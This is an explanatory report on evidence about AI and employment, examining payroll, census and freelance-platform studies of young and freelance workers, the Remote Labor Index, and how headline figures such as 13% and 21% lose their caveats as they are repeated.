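ADP runs payroll for companies that together employ more than 25 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included only full-time employees with a recorded job title, at companies with records for every month from January 2021 to July 2025. That left 3.5 to 5 million people a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. By comparison, the government's household survey reaches about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

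ADP's staff had matched more than 7,000 job titles to official occupation codes. The economists used scores from an earlier study to sort those occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. In that study, GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes. Software developers and customer service agents rank near the top, and nursing aides rank at the bottom. The scores are as rough as other exposure scores, but they only determine which group a worker belongs to, and the employment figures are headcounts.

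Between late 2022 and July 2025, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6%, while the number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 9%.

This comparison could mislead if young people in exposed jobs tend to work for companies in trouble. To deal with that, the economists estimated an equation separately for each age group:

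log(expected number of workers) = *a*(company, exposure group) + *b*(company, month) + *g*(exposure group, month)

The term *a* accounts for companies that always employ more programmers than cleaners, and *b* accounts for anything that affects a whole company in a given month, such as a hiring freeze. The term *g* measures whether the more exposed groups shrank compared with the least exposed group in the same company. For 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group, *g* had fallen by 12 log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. For older workers, the estimates were much smaller and not statistically significant.

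A fall of 12 log points is an 11.3% fall. Reversing it would take a 12.7% rise, which may be where the 13% figure came from.

The equation's other limits matter more than rounding. It covers only fairly large employers, because a company needed at least ten workers in the age group every month to be included. It also can't remove the effect of a shock that hits one kind of job across many companies. If employers everywhere hired too many young programmers in 2021 and then stopped, the correction would show up as an effect of exposure to AI.

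### How a 13% decline can cost no jobs

Suppose some companies start with 100 young workers in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones. All four outcomes in this invented table are relative declines of about 13%.

| Outcome | Exposed | Less exposed | Change in young workers' jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups grow | 100 → 104 | 100 → 120 | +24 |
| The exposed group stands still | 100 → 100 | 100 → 115 | +15 |
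| The exposed group shrinks, the other grows | 100 → 94 | 100 → 108 | +2 |
| The exposed group shrinks, the other stands still | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | −13 |

In every row, the exposed number divided by the less exposed number is about 0.87. The payroll data looked more like the third row than the last, which is the one most readers of the headline would picture.

Even in the last row, it's possible that nobody lost a job. Workers leave the age group when they turn 26, so the group shrinks if companies don't hire enough new people in their early twenties.

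### The 13% becomes 16%, then 19%

In November 2025 the economists raised the figure to 16%, using data through September. In August 2026 they published 19%, using data through June. The 19% figure measures something different from the earlier two, so the rise from 13% to 19% doesn't show that the decline grew by half in a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues now compare the two most exposed groups with the other three without using the equation. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. By this measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in the next eleven months.

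About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If nursing homes hired more young aides, the gap would widen even if nothing changed for young programmers.

The economists say they prefer the new measure because it requires no modelling choices. An appendix to the same revision gives another reason to stop quoting the old one. After improving how they match job titles to exposure scores and filling in missing job titles from workers' other records, they reran the original equation with the original rules about which companies to include. The decline for the most exposed group shrank from 11.7 log points to 5.3 and was no longer statistically significant, while the decline for the second most exposed group grew from 10.5 to 12.8. With looser rules about which companies to include, the declines were 6.8 and 11.3 log points, both statistically significant.

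The calculation that produced the 13% now gives about 5%. The second most exposed group shows a larger decline than the most exposed one, which doesn't fit the idea that more exposure means fewer jobs, though the exposure scores may be too rough to separate neighbouring groups. Researchers still cite the old number. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), released three months after the revision, quotes the 13%, but it keeps the word "relative" and warns against using the figure as a forecast for banking.

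In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote, "We do not see widespread, economy-wide job displacement associated with AI." Across all ages, employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

That reassurance is limited too, because the sample includes only companies that stayed in it throughout, and surviving companies tend to grow faster than the economy. Like the surveys of executives, the sample misses any firms that AI helped to close.

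### Do official records agree?

ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and have more staff in exposed occupations. Outside researchers can't examine the payroll records, although the Stanford economists publish monthly results by occupation. ADP helps fund their lab and can review papers before publication to protect confidential information. Independent data are therefore valuable.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed group fell behind those in the least exposed group by 13 percentage points in the payroll data, but by only 2 in the Census survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the Census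 survey. The results differ most in education, health care and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs did much better in the Census data. Changes to the Census Bureau's population estimates explain some of the difference. The payroll finding therefore looks fairly reliable for the office industries people usually have in mind, but it probably overstates the gap in the economy as a whole.

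*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the monthly household survey to measure how much worse young workers did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in all others. It then subtracts the same difference for workers aged 30 to 49. The table compares the period from July 2025 to September 2026 with January to October 2022.

| Change in employment, log points | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Difference |
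|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 25 | +0.2 | +7.9 | −7.7 |
| Ages 30 to 49 | +8.6 | +3.6 | +5.0 |

Subtracting 5.0 from −7.7 gives −12.7 log points, or about −12%. This is close to the famous 13%, but the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed. About 40% of the difference comes from older workers doing well in exposed jobs.

The household survey result is also fragile. For November 2022 to June 2025, almost the same period as the original Stanford study, the contrast was −1.8 log points, indistinguishable from zero. The survey is too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 11 points over that period. When Meng and Chen gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the later contrast shrank from −12.7 to −2.0.

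The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on employers' administrative records, give a worse picture. In the 21 states with long enough records, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI fell by 14.3 log points, about 13%, between 2022 and late 2025. It rose by 8.2 log points in other industries. But the records don't list occupations, so Meng and Chen had to rank industries by exposure instead. A young receptionist at a software company counts as exposed, while a young programmer at a hospital may not.

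A 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Tucker found a 12.4% decline for the same age group, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (2026). Tucker used the same indicators, so the two results are not independent.

### Has this happened before?

Young workers may always fall behind when employers are nervous, with or without AI. Meng and Chen repeated their calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008 to 2009 and their aftermaths, when generative AI was not a factor, using the same ranking of industries. Comparing exposed industries with others and young workers with older ones, they found contrasts of −16.8 and −19.3 log points, compared with −17.8 in the recent period.

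They also calculated the contrast for 30 overlapping three-year periods outside the 2008 to 2009 recession, and nearly all the results fell between −8.4 and +8.3. The recent decline is therefore large for normal times but typical of a recession, and the United States did not have one between 2022 and 2025. Employment of older workers in exposed industries also fell in the earlier slumps but not this time, which fits the Stanford finding that the decline is limited to young workers.

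In another test, Meng and Chen shuffled the "exposed" labels among industries 999 times to see how often chance would produce a contrast as large as the one they found. This almost never happened when any industry could receive any label, but it happened about one time in eight when they shuffled labels only within broad sectors. This suggests that the contrast is largely between whole sectors, so anything else that hurt young people in those sectors would produce much the same pattern. Meng and Chen chose these tests after seeing their main results and call them exploratory.

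### Fewer hires or more departures?

The Stanford economists attribute the gap to weaker hiring. Since 2022, departures of young workers have fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If employers were replacing young staff with AI, departures from the most exposed occupations should have fallen less or risen.

Meng and Chen found that either hiring or departures can appear to be the main source of young workers' relative job loss in the same records, depending on how researchers count. Suppose a company hires a graduate in April and she leaves in May. One method counts a hire and a departure. Another counts only people still on the payroll at the end of June, so it records neither. Under the first method, hiring accounts for 4.6 log points of the loss and departures for 19.1. Under the second, hiring accounts for 14.8 and departures for 8.9. The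 total is 23.7 both times.

Employers were also changing what they asked for in job advertisements. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to score the tasks in a sample of 9.4 million US postings from 2021 to mid-2025 for exposure to AI. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, then fell and has only partly recovered. From late 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, 39% came from rewriting the jobs they still advertised, and the rest came from a combination of the two. Both kinds of change were important for junior jobs.

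If employers are rewriting jobs, a fixed score for each occupation becomes less accurate over time. A junior accountant hired in 2025 may do fewer of the tasks that made accounting look exposed. The timing fits the spread of AI tools at work, but the postings don't show why employers made the changes.

Studies of companies that adopted AI also disagree. Meng and Chen cite work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found slower hiring of juniors at those companies, and a study by Baird and colleagues that linked the use of Copilot, a coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. As with the Ramp study, neither result proves that AI was the cause.

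### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

The main objection to an AI explanation is that the downturn started too early, as two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), argue in *Looking for the Ladder*. Advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Nearly half of the decline for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not offer companies a version of ChatGPT with stronger data protection until that August.

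Iscenko and Curto Millet also note that about 38% of people in the most exposed occupations work in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% of those in the least exposed. They consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty.

Their best argument is that a general hiring slowdown would reduce employment most among the youngest workers, even if employers weren't targeting junior jobs. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop all hiring for a year but lay nobody off. Employment at ages 22 to 25 falls by 25%, because the 25-year-olds move into the next age group and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Other age groups stay the same size. Job postings support this explanation, since advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

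Google sells AI and benefits if people blame something else. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), using published estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average, partly because construction is very sensitive and hardly exposed. In their August revision, allowing for interest rates narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

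The reply isn't conclusive, because its estimates of sensitivity to interest rates date from before 2020, cover workers of all ages together and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. They may miss the effect of higher rates on software companies that depend on investors' money. Meng and Chen tried a similar test and concluded that they could not rule out interest rates.

The Stanford economists qualified their claim about timing. Once they allowed for shocks to individual companies, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accepted that earlier losses were probably due at least partly to other causes. The later date makes an AI effect more plausible, because companies had usable tools by then. But a chart of AI's effect that starts in late 2022 includes losses that AI probably didn't cause.

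They make a better case against the pandemic explanation. Exposed occupations held up well in 2020, and young workers in them gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed jobs. If the later decline were only the end of that boom, it should have stopped around November 2022, when the gain was gone. Instead, young workers in exposed occupations went on to fall about 17 points behind.

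Education is a bigger problem for the researchers. When they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves from 18 points to 9. In a second sample, which includes companies with shorter records, it shrinks from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Graduates may have had a hard time for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at what people learn at university, in which case removing the effect of education also removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because none of the least exposed occupations has more than 35% graduates. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* adds that employment rates have lagged for young adults at every level of education, so competition with chatbots can't be the only cause.

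Studies disagree on whether AI exposure still predicts a fall in junior hiring after accounting for remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that it mostly does not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same calculation on payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted the fall, while remote work did not. The two teams defined "junior" differently, one by type of position and the other by age, which may partly explain the disagreement.

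Two findings support the AI explanation more directly. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to hand over whole tasks rather than to help with their own work. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. Interest rates would not obviously produce either pattern. But when Meng and Chen looked for the first pattern in the household survey, the result was too imprecise to confirm it.

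Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis have published support for both sides. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes young adults' difficulties to a market in which companies are doing little hiring or firing. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in the bank's district to AI's effect on demand for workers. The share of young people with a job also rose in that district. Brynjolfsson's summary to Fortune (2026) was "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

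### Evidence from other countries

Denmark has some of the most detailed evidence, because researchers there can link official records on individual workers to their workplaces' use of AI. A 2025 study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, summarised by Iscenko and Curto Millet, found essentially no effect on workers' earnings or hours, and no change in job creation or destruction at workplaces that adopted AI. Young workers' employment fell in Denmark, but adoption of AI did not explain the decline.

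This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of exposed occupations, because it separates workplaces that use AI from those that don't. But it would miss an effect that reaches all workplaces, for example if employers without AI also held back on hiring because they expected to need fewer juniors. A study from 2025 also provides little evidence about the more capable systems that companies have bought since.

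Elsewhere in Europe, the results look more like the American ones:

- In Britain, companies with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
- In France, Palladino and colleagues found both less hiring and fewer terminated contracts among young people in highly exposed jobs, as Meng and Chen report. That fits a shortage of openings better than a wave of dismissals.
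- In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues warn that employment rules favouring longer-serving staff could also produce losses among the young, so an age gap alone doesn't prove that technology is replacing them.

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) found that early-career employment shrank after 2022 in both the United States and the European Union, with larger relative declines in groups more exposed to AI. But the European Central Bank, like the Federal Reserve, raised interest rates in 2022, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of higher borrowing costs.

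*The Weakest Link*, from the Canadian research centre CSLS, estimates that weak hiring accounts for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment in Canada, and job losses for very little. This reveals little about the cause, because employers would hire fewer young people whether they had replaced beginners with software or were waiting for business to improve.

In 2025, economists estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen 13% behind employment of people the same age in the least exposed ones, within the same companies. This does not mean that 13% of young workers' jobs disappeared. The same calculation on improved data now gives about 5%, and the economists have replaced it with a simpler comparison that shows a 19% gap. Payroll and administrative records both suggest that young people are finding it harder to get into exposed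 work, but they don't show how much of this is due to AI.

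## Falling demand for freelancers

Payroll records leave out freelancers, who sell their work one project at a time. A client who no longer needs a freelancer lays nobody off and doesn't advertise the next project. Many clients on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr did this within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The drop in demand for freelance writing is the clearest early evidence that AI has replaced paid human work.

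Journalists often present such results as findings about jobs in general. For example, Fast Company Middle East's *AI is already taking jobs, research shows* is about a 21% drop in advertisements for certain projects on one freelance site.

Most of the percentages people cite come from three studies of ChatGPT's first ten months: *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* by Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), *Who Is AI Replacing?* by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) and *Winners and losers of generative AI* by Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025). A newer study, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* by Siddiq and Zhang (2026), follows Upwork freelancers until March 2026.

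| Study | Platform and period | What it counts | Affected work | Comparison | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Jobs and earnings of about 79,000 freelancers | Writing, editing and proofreading | Less affected occupations | −2% jobs, −5.2% earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | Unnamed platform, July 2021 to July 2023 | 1.2 million job posts | Writing, software and engineering | Data entry, audio and video | −21% |
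| Teutloff and colleagues | Unnamed platform, January 2021 to September 2023 | More than 3 million job posts | 12 groups of skills that AI could replace | 45 groups it would not affect | −25% |
| Siddiq and Zhang | Upwork, January 2021 to March 2026 | 2.26 million contracts | The most exposed category, translation | A category with no exposure | −7% |

### How a 30% fall became 21%

All four studies use a method called *difference-in-differences*. Researchers sort work into kinds that AI should affect a lot and kinds it should affect little, measure how each changed after ChatGPT's release, and subtract one change from the other. With changes measured in logarithms, the calculation is:

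effect of ChatGPT = change in affected work − change in comparison work

In Demirci and colleagues' data, posts for writing, software and engineering jobs fell by about 30% on average after the release, while posts for data entry, audio and video jobs fell by about 12%. The first group therefore declined by 21% relative to the second (0.695 / 0.881 = 0.79). Fast Company Middle East reported that demand for the affected jobs had fallen by 21%. Leaving out the comparison made the fall sound smaller than it was.

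Like the payroll comparisons of young workers, the subtraction accounts for a general slump but not for a shock that affects only writing, such as companies cutting their marketing budgets.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The first row of the table below is the published result, and the others are rough recalculations from the averages in the paper.

| Compared with | Writing | Software, app and web development | Engineering |
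|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry, audio and video | −30% | −21% | −10% |
| Data entry only | −22% | −11% | 0% |
| Audio and video only | −34% | −25% | −16% |

Data entry is an odd example of work that AI leaves alone, since copying figures into spreadsheets is fairly obvious to automate. If chatbots were already doing some of this work, the published 21% is too low. If instead the platform was losing clients of every kind while video work was popular for unrelated reasons, 21% is too high.

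In the study by Teutloff and colleagues, by contrast, the comparison group grew. The number of posts for skills that AI could replace fell by only 7%, so posts for unaffected skills must have risen by about a quarter to produce a relative decline of 25%.

They had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label 116 groups of skills, and overruled it where they disagreed. Only 12 groups were labelled replaceable, and results varied widely among them. Posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59% relative to the unaffected groups, and posts for translating Western European languages fell by 23%. Demirci and colleagues had left translation out because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it.

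Demand for some kinds of work grew. Job posts for machine-learning work rose by 24%, and posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. *AI and Jobs* (2023), which counted completed jobs instead of posts, also found increases in markets where ChatGPT mainly made freelancers more productive and decreases where it mainly replaced them.

The evidence that AI caused the losses is fairly good. The affected and comparison groups in Hui and colleagues' data had followed similar paths before ChatGPT. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts fell further in categories where more people were searching Google for ways to use ChatGPT. Both teams also found that designers lost work after image generators were released earlier in 2022. But the image generators came out only months before ChatGPT, and interest rates were rising at the time of both launches, so the image generator results are not fully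 independent evidence.

### Why 2% is probably closer to 14%

The 2% fall in writers' jobs, the smallest of the famous figures, probably understates the loss. Hui and colleagues measured jobs on a scale that works like a logarithm but allows zeros. Changes on this scale approximate percentages only when the numbers are large, and most freelancers in the data got no new job in most months.

In their more detailed results, a writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, which means about 12 in 100 writers must have found work each month before ChatGPT. Writers who still found work took 4.7% fewer jobs.

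Suppose those 12 writers took three jobs each, or 36 in total. Afterwards, 10.8 writers would find work and take 2.86 jobs each, or about 31 in total, a fall of 14%. That is much nearer to the 21% and 25% falls in the other studies. The 5.2% fall in earnings has the same problem.

Siddiq and Zhang's 7% is also on an adjusted scale, because they added one to each freelancer's number of contracts before taking logarithms. For a freelancer with two contracts a quarter, a 7% fall in "contracts plus one" is a fall of about 10% in contracts. The 7% applies only to translators, the most exposed group. The average freelancer was about a third as exposed, which by the same method implies a fall of a little over 2% on the adjusted scale.

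Both Upwork studies also miss some of the people who did worst, because the data leave out anyone who had given up and closed an account before the researchers collected profiles. Hui and colleagues collected them in April 2023, and Siddiq and Zhang in March 2026.

Counts of job posts can err in the other direction, because a post isn't a contract. Demirci and colleagues report that clients on the platform they studied awarded as few as 25% of posts, so 100 posts might lead to only 25 contracts. If the 21 posts that disappeared came from people who were only testing prices and now ask a chatbot instead, freelancers lost no work. If they all came from clients who would have hired someone, freelancers lost 21 of those 25 contracts. The actual loss is presumably somewhere in between. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, the version published in a journal in 2025, adds that freelancers faced more competition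 for the remaining posts.

### Upwork since 2023

Losses have grown since 2023, when ChatGPT was far weaker than current systems. Siddiq and Zhang estimate the gap between the most exposed and unexposed categories at 9.6% in the year to March 2026, compared with 7% over the whole period after ChatGPT's release. Clients in exposed categories also moved towards cheaper freelancers, so a translator could keep the same number of contracts and still earn less. In those categories, education, experience and reputation became less useful for predicting who got hired.

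Simple counts of posts have fallen much faster. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites the data firm Vollna's analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025. Posts fell in 11 of 12 categories, by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell by 29.3% and all posts by 19.1%, so entry-level posts fell by about 13% relative to all posts.

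These counts have no comparison group, so they include clients who left for any reason. They also show why the usual method of comparing job categories is becoming less reliable. In early 2023, researchers could reasonably treat audio editing as work that AI barely affected. By 2026, AI could do some of the work in almost every category on these sites. If it is now reducing demand in all of them, comparing categories will hide much of its effect.

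According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), content-writing job posts on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of all job posts between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Content writing's share of ChatGPT use was also about three times what its share of Upwork posts had been.

Demand has fallen most for small jobs. Teutloff and colleagues found that the early losses were concentrated in projects lasting one to three weeks, and according to Huxiu, Upwork told investors in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Losing many small jobs reduces the number of job posts far more than it reduces the amount clients spend. Freelancers still sold $914 million of work through Upwork in the third quarter of 2026, and Upwork (2026) told investors that its business was moving towards larger clients and more complex work. Its competitor Fiverr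 is trying to make the same shift, and cut its financial forecasts in July, according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026).

### Three cents for every dollar

If companies are replacing freelancers with AI, their spending should move from one to the other. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) looks for this shift in the expense records of customers of Ramp, Stevens's employer. It covers companies that paid a freelance marketplace in both the first and second quarters of 2022. The share of these companies' total spending that went to marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that used marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

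Some of that decline would have happened without AI. A company that needed a logo in 2022 may not need another in 2025. Every company in the sample was using marketplaces at the start, so the share using them could only fall. Data on companies that used marketplaces in 2018 might show how many normally stop within three years, but Stevens doesn't make that comparison. Total marketplace spending only began to shrink in the third quarter of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release.

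Stevens also compared heavy users of marketplaces with light ones. For every dollar that the heaviest users cut from marketplace spending, their spending on AI rose by three cents. Among the next-heaviest users, it rose by thirty cents. A headline claiming that AI does a dollar's worth of freelance work for three cents would be misleading, because the calculation leaves out AI bought from Google and Microsoft, and the wages of employees who now do the work with a chatbot. Some companies may also have dropped the project or hired someone. In the other Ramp study, the companies that spent the most on AI were adding staff.

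Clients can also leave a platform and still hire freelancers, either by going directly to someone they already know or by using another site. Fiverr's chief executive blames an upheaval in internet search, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026). If fewer people find Fiverr through search engines, it will lose clients in every category. AI may be partly responsible, since people now ask chatbots questions they used to type into Google, but losing a client this way is different from losing the work to software.

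In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), researchers interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing work or demand for freelancers, and 13 were in both groups. One graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes. Thirty interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they do show that a client who still pays a freelancer may be buying much less human work than before, which counts of posts and contracts would miss.

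### From freelance projects to payroll jobs

Freelance markets react quickly because clients can easily change their minds. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Hui told his university, in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023). Employers have contracts to honour, and most jobs combine many tasks. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* lists answering emails, attending meetings and managing staff as examples. If AI can write product descriptions, a client stops buying them from freelancers. A marketing assistant who writes them as part of her job still has other work to do, and her employer can change the job, as Wang and colleagues found many employers doing.

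Platform work is also a small and unusual part of the labour market. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.3 million people worldwide worked full-time through such platforms in 2020, less than 0.1% of all workers. The freelancers in Hui and colleagues' data earned an average of about $200 a month on Upwork, so many of them probably lose only some extra income when they lose a project. Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to ordinary employment.

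Freelance demand could still work as an early signal, because clients can choose a chatbot over a person right away, while employers with the same preference may take years to act on it. The timing fits so far, since demand for freelance writers fell in early 2023 and the relative decline among young workers in payroll records became statistically significant only in 2024. But one case can't show how long the delay usually is, or how much of the loss would carry over to employees.

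Teutloff and colleagues found fewer freelance posts for beginners even in work where AI was supposed to help people. They suggest that companies may need fewer novice freelancers because AI has made their own junior staff more productive. In that case, falling demand for freelancers could be a misleading sign of wider job losses, because AI would be helping employees keep their jobs.

### The Remote Labor Index

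Falling demand shows what clients have stopped buying, which isn't the same as what AI can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured what AI can do, using 240 real projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis, most of them bought from freelancers. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version a professional delivered. The typical project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few cost more than $10,000.

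An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best of six agents scored 2.5%, meaning about six of its projects passed. Some agents delivered corrupted files, and one video ran for eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes.

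Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean that AI has replaced 41.3% of freelancers. The score counts every project equally, regardless of its value. In 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, which were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. The index also leaves out some kinds of software development and projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so an agent that scored 100% could still be worse than people at tutoring or managing a project.

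A client also doesn't know in advance which projects the agent will get right. The evaluators took about 11 minutes per project, with a professional's finished version to compare against. A client who gives an agent 100 projects would have to find the 59 failures without such a version, then pay someone to redo them. Checking a $200 logo may be easy, but the client may not be able to tell whether an engineering drawing is correct. But if the Jevons paradox applies, clients might order more work, some of which would still need a freelancer.

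Clients can also replace freelancers before AI agents can complete whole projects. Job posts for writing fell by 30% relative to other work within eight months of ChatGPT's release, yet more than two years after that the best agent could complete only one project in 40. Clients who stopped hiring writers in 2023 needed a passable short draft they could correct themselves, not a whole project finished to a professional standard. The freelance studies stop by mid-2026, so they don't cover what clients did once agents could complete two projects in five.

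The 21% figure is how much further posts for writing, software and engineering projects fell than posts for data entry, audio and video on one freelance platform in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. Together with the other studies, it is good evidence that clients used AI instead of freelancers for some short writing and translation jobs. It is weak evidence of how many people lost their livelihoods, and it can't be applied to payroll jobs. The 41.3% figure is the share of a fixed set of freelance projects that the best reported AI agent could complete as well as a professional in November 2026. It doesn't measure how many freelancers have lost work.

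## How the numbers spread and what they do in policy

Journalists reported a study of one freelance site as news that AI was taking jobs in general, and people changed most of the other figures in similar ways as they repeated them. The table compares the eight cases, one of which has two rows because it covered two figures.

| Figure | Producer | What it measured | What repetition turned it into | Direction of the error |
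|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% of US jobs | Frey and Osborne | Jobs in occupations that computers could probably take over eventually | Workers who may lose their jobs in the coming decade | Overstates |
| 300 million jobs | Goldman Sachs | Work AI could technically do, in full-time equivalents | Jobs that will be lost | Overstates losses, understates how many people's work could change |
| 11.7% of the workforce | Chopra and colleagues | Share of US wages paid for skills that match existing AI tools | Workers AI can already replace | Overstates |
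| 97 million US jobs | Senate HELP Committee minority staff | A chatbot's ratings of what technology could do within ten years | A Senate finding about job losses | Overstates |
| 92 million jobs | World Economic Forum | Jobs that large employers expected to disappear by 2030 for any structural reason | Jobs lost to AI | Overstates about tenfold |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Dario Amodei | One chief executive's opinion of what could happen by 2030 | What "experts" predict | Overstates the evidence |
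| 142,393 job cuts | Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Cuts that employers announced and blamed on AI | Jobs already lost to AI | Overstates announced losses, misses unannounced ones |
| 13% fall for young workers | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Decline relative to the least exposed occupations | A plain 13% fall | Overstates |
| 21% fall in freelance posts | Demirci and colleagues | Decline relative to other posts on one site | A plain 21% fall, or a finding about all jobs | Understates the fall in posts, overstates its reach |

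Most of these changes exaggerate job losses because the words people drop, such as "equivalent", "relative" and "announced", limit the claim. This happens even to figures based on good data. The 13% relative decline comes from millions of payroll records, but the personality-test site HIGH5 lists it as a fall of about 13% in young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs. In the same records, their employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs had fallen by 6%.

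*59 AI Job Statistics*, a page from National University in the US, lists 300 million jobs that "could be lost to AI" and gives this as 9.1% of all jobs worldwide. Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could do 18% of the world's work. The university, or whoever it copied, seems to have divided 300 million full-time equivalents by the roughly 3.3 billion people who have a job of any kind. The result exaggerates the job losses but halves the share of work that AI could do.

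### How a number loses its caveats

Researchers usually state the limits of a figure in their report, but press officers often leave them out, and headline writers have only about ten words. Smith (2025) opens *MIT report*, his Fortune article on the Iceberg Index, by saying that AI can perform work "equal to nearly 12% of U.S. jobs". This is slightly inaccurate because the figure is a share of wages, but it does describe an amount of work, whereas the headline refers to AI replacing nearly 12% of the workforce.

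Fortune (2025) did something similar with the World Economic Forum's employer survey. Its headline described the roughly 40% of employers who expected AI to reduce their staff as bosses with "plans to fire you". The article reports that 51% planned to move staff from shrinking roles into growing ones. Wilkins, in *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work*, describes a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in which one in five full-time workers said AI had taken over parts of their job. The headline says AI has replaced work for 20% of jobs, but a worker who no longer types up meeting notes would count towards that 20%.

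Statistics pages, which companies publish to attract people searching the web, then collect the headlines into long lists of figures with a line or two of explanation each. Howarth writes in the opening summary of *70+ Stats On AI Replacing Jobs (2026)* that 92 million jobs "could be lost to AI by 2030", but further down he attributes the same 92 million to "AI and other structural labor market transformation". Anyone who copies from the summary will miss the broader cause. He also gives Amodei's range of 10% to 20% unemployment as 20% and credits it to CNN.

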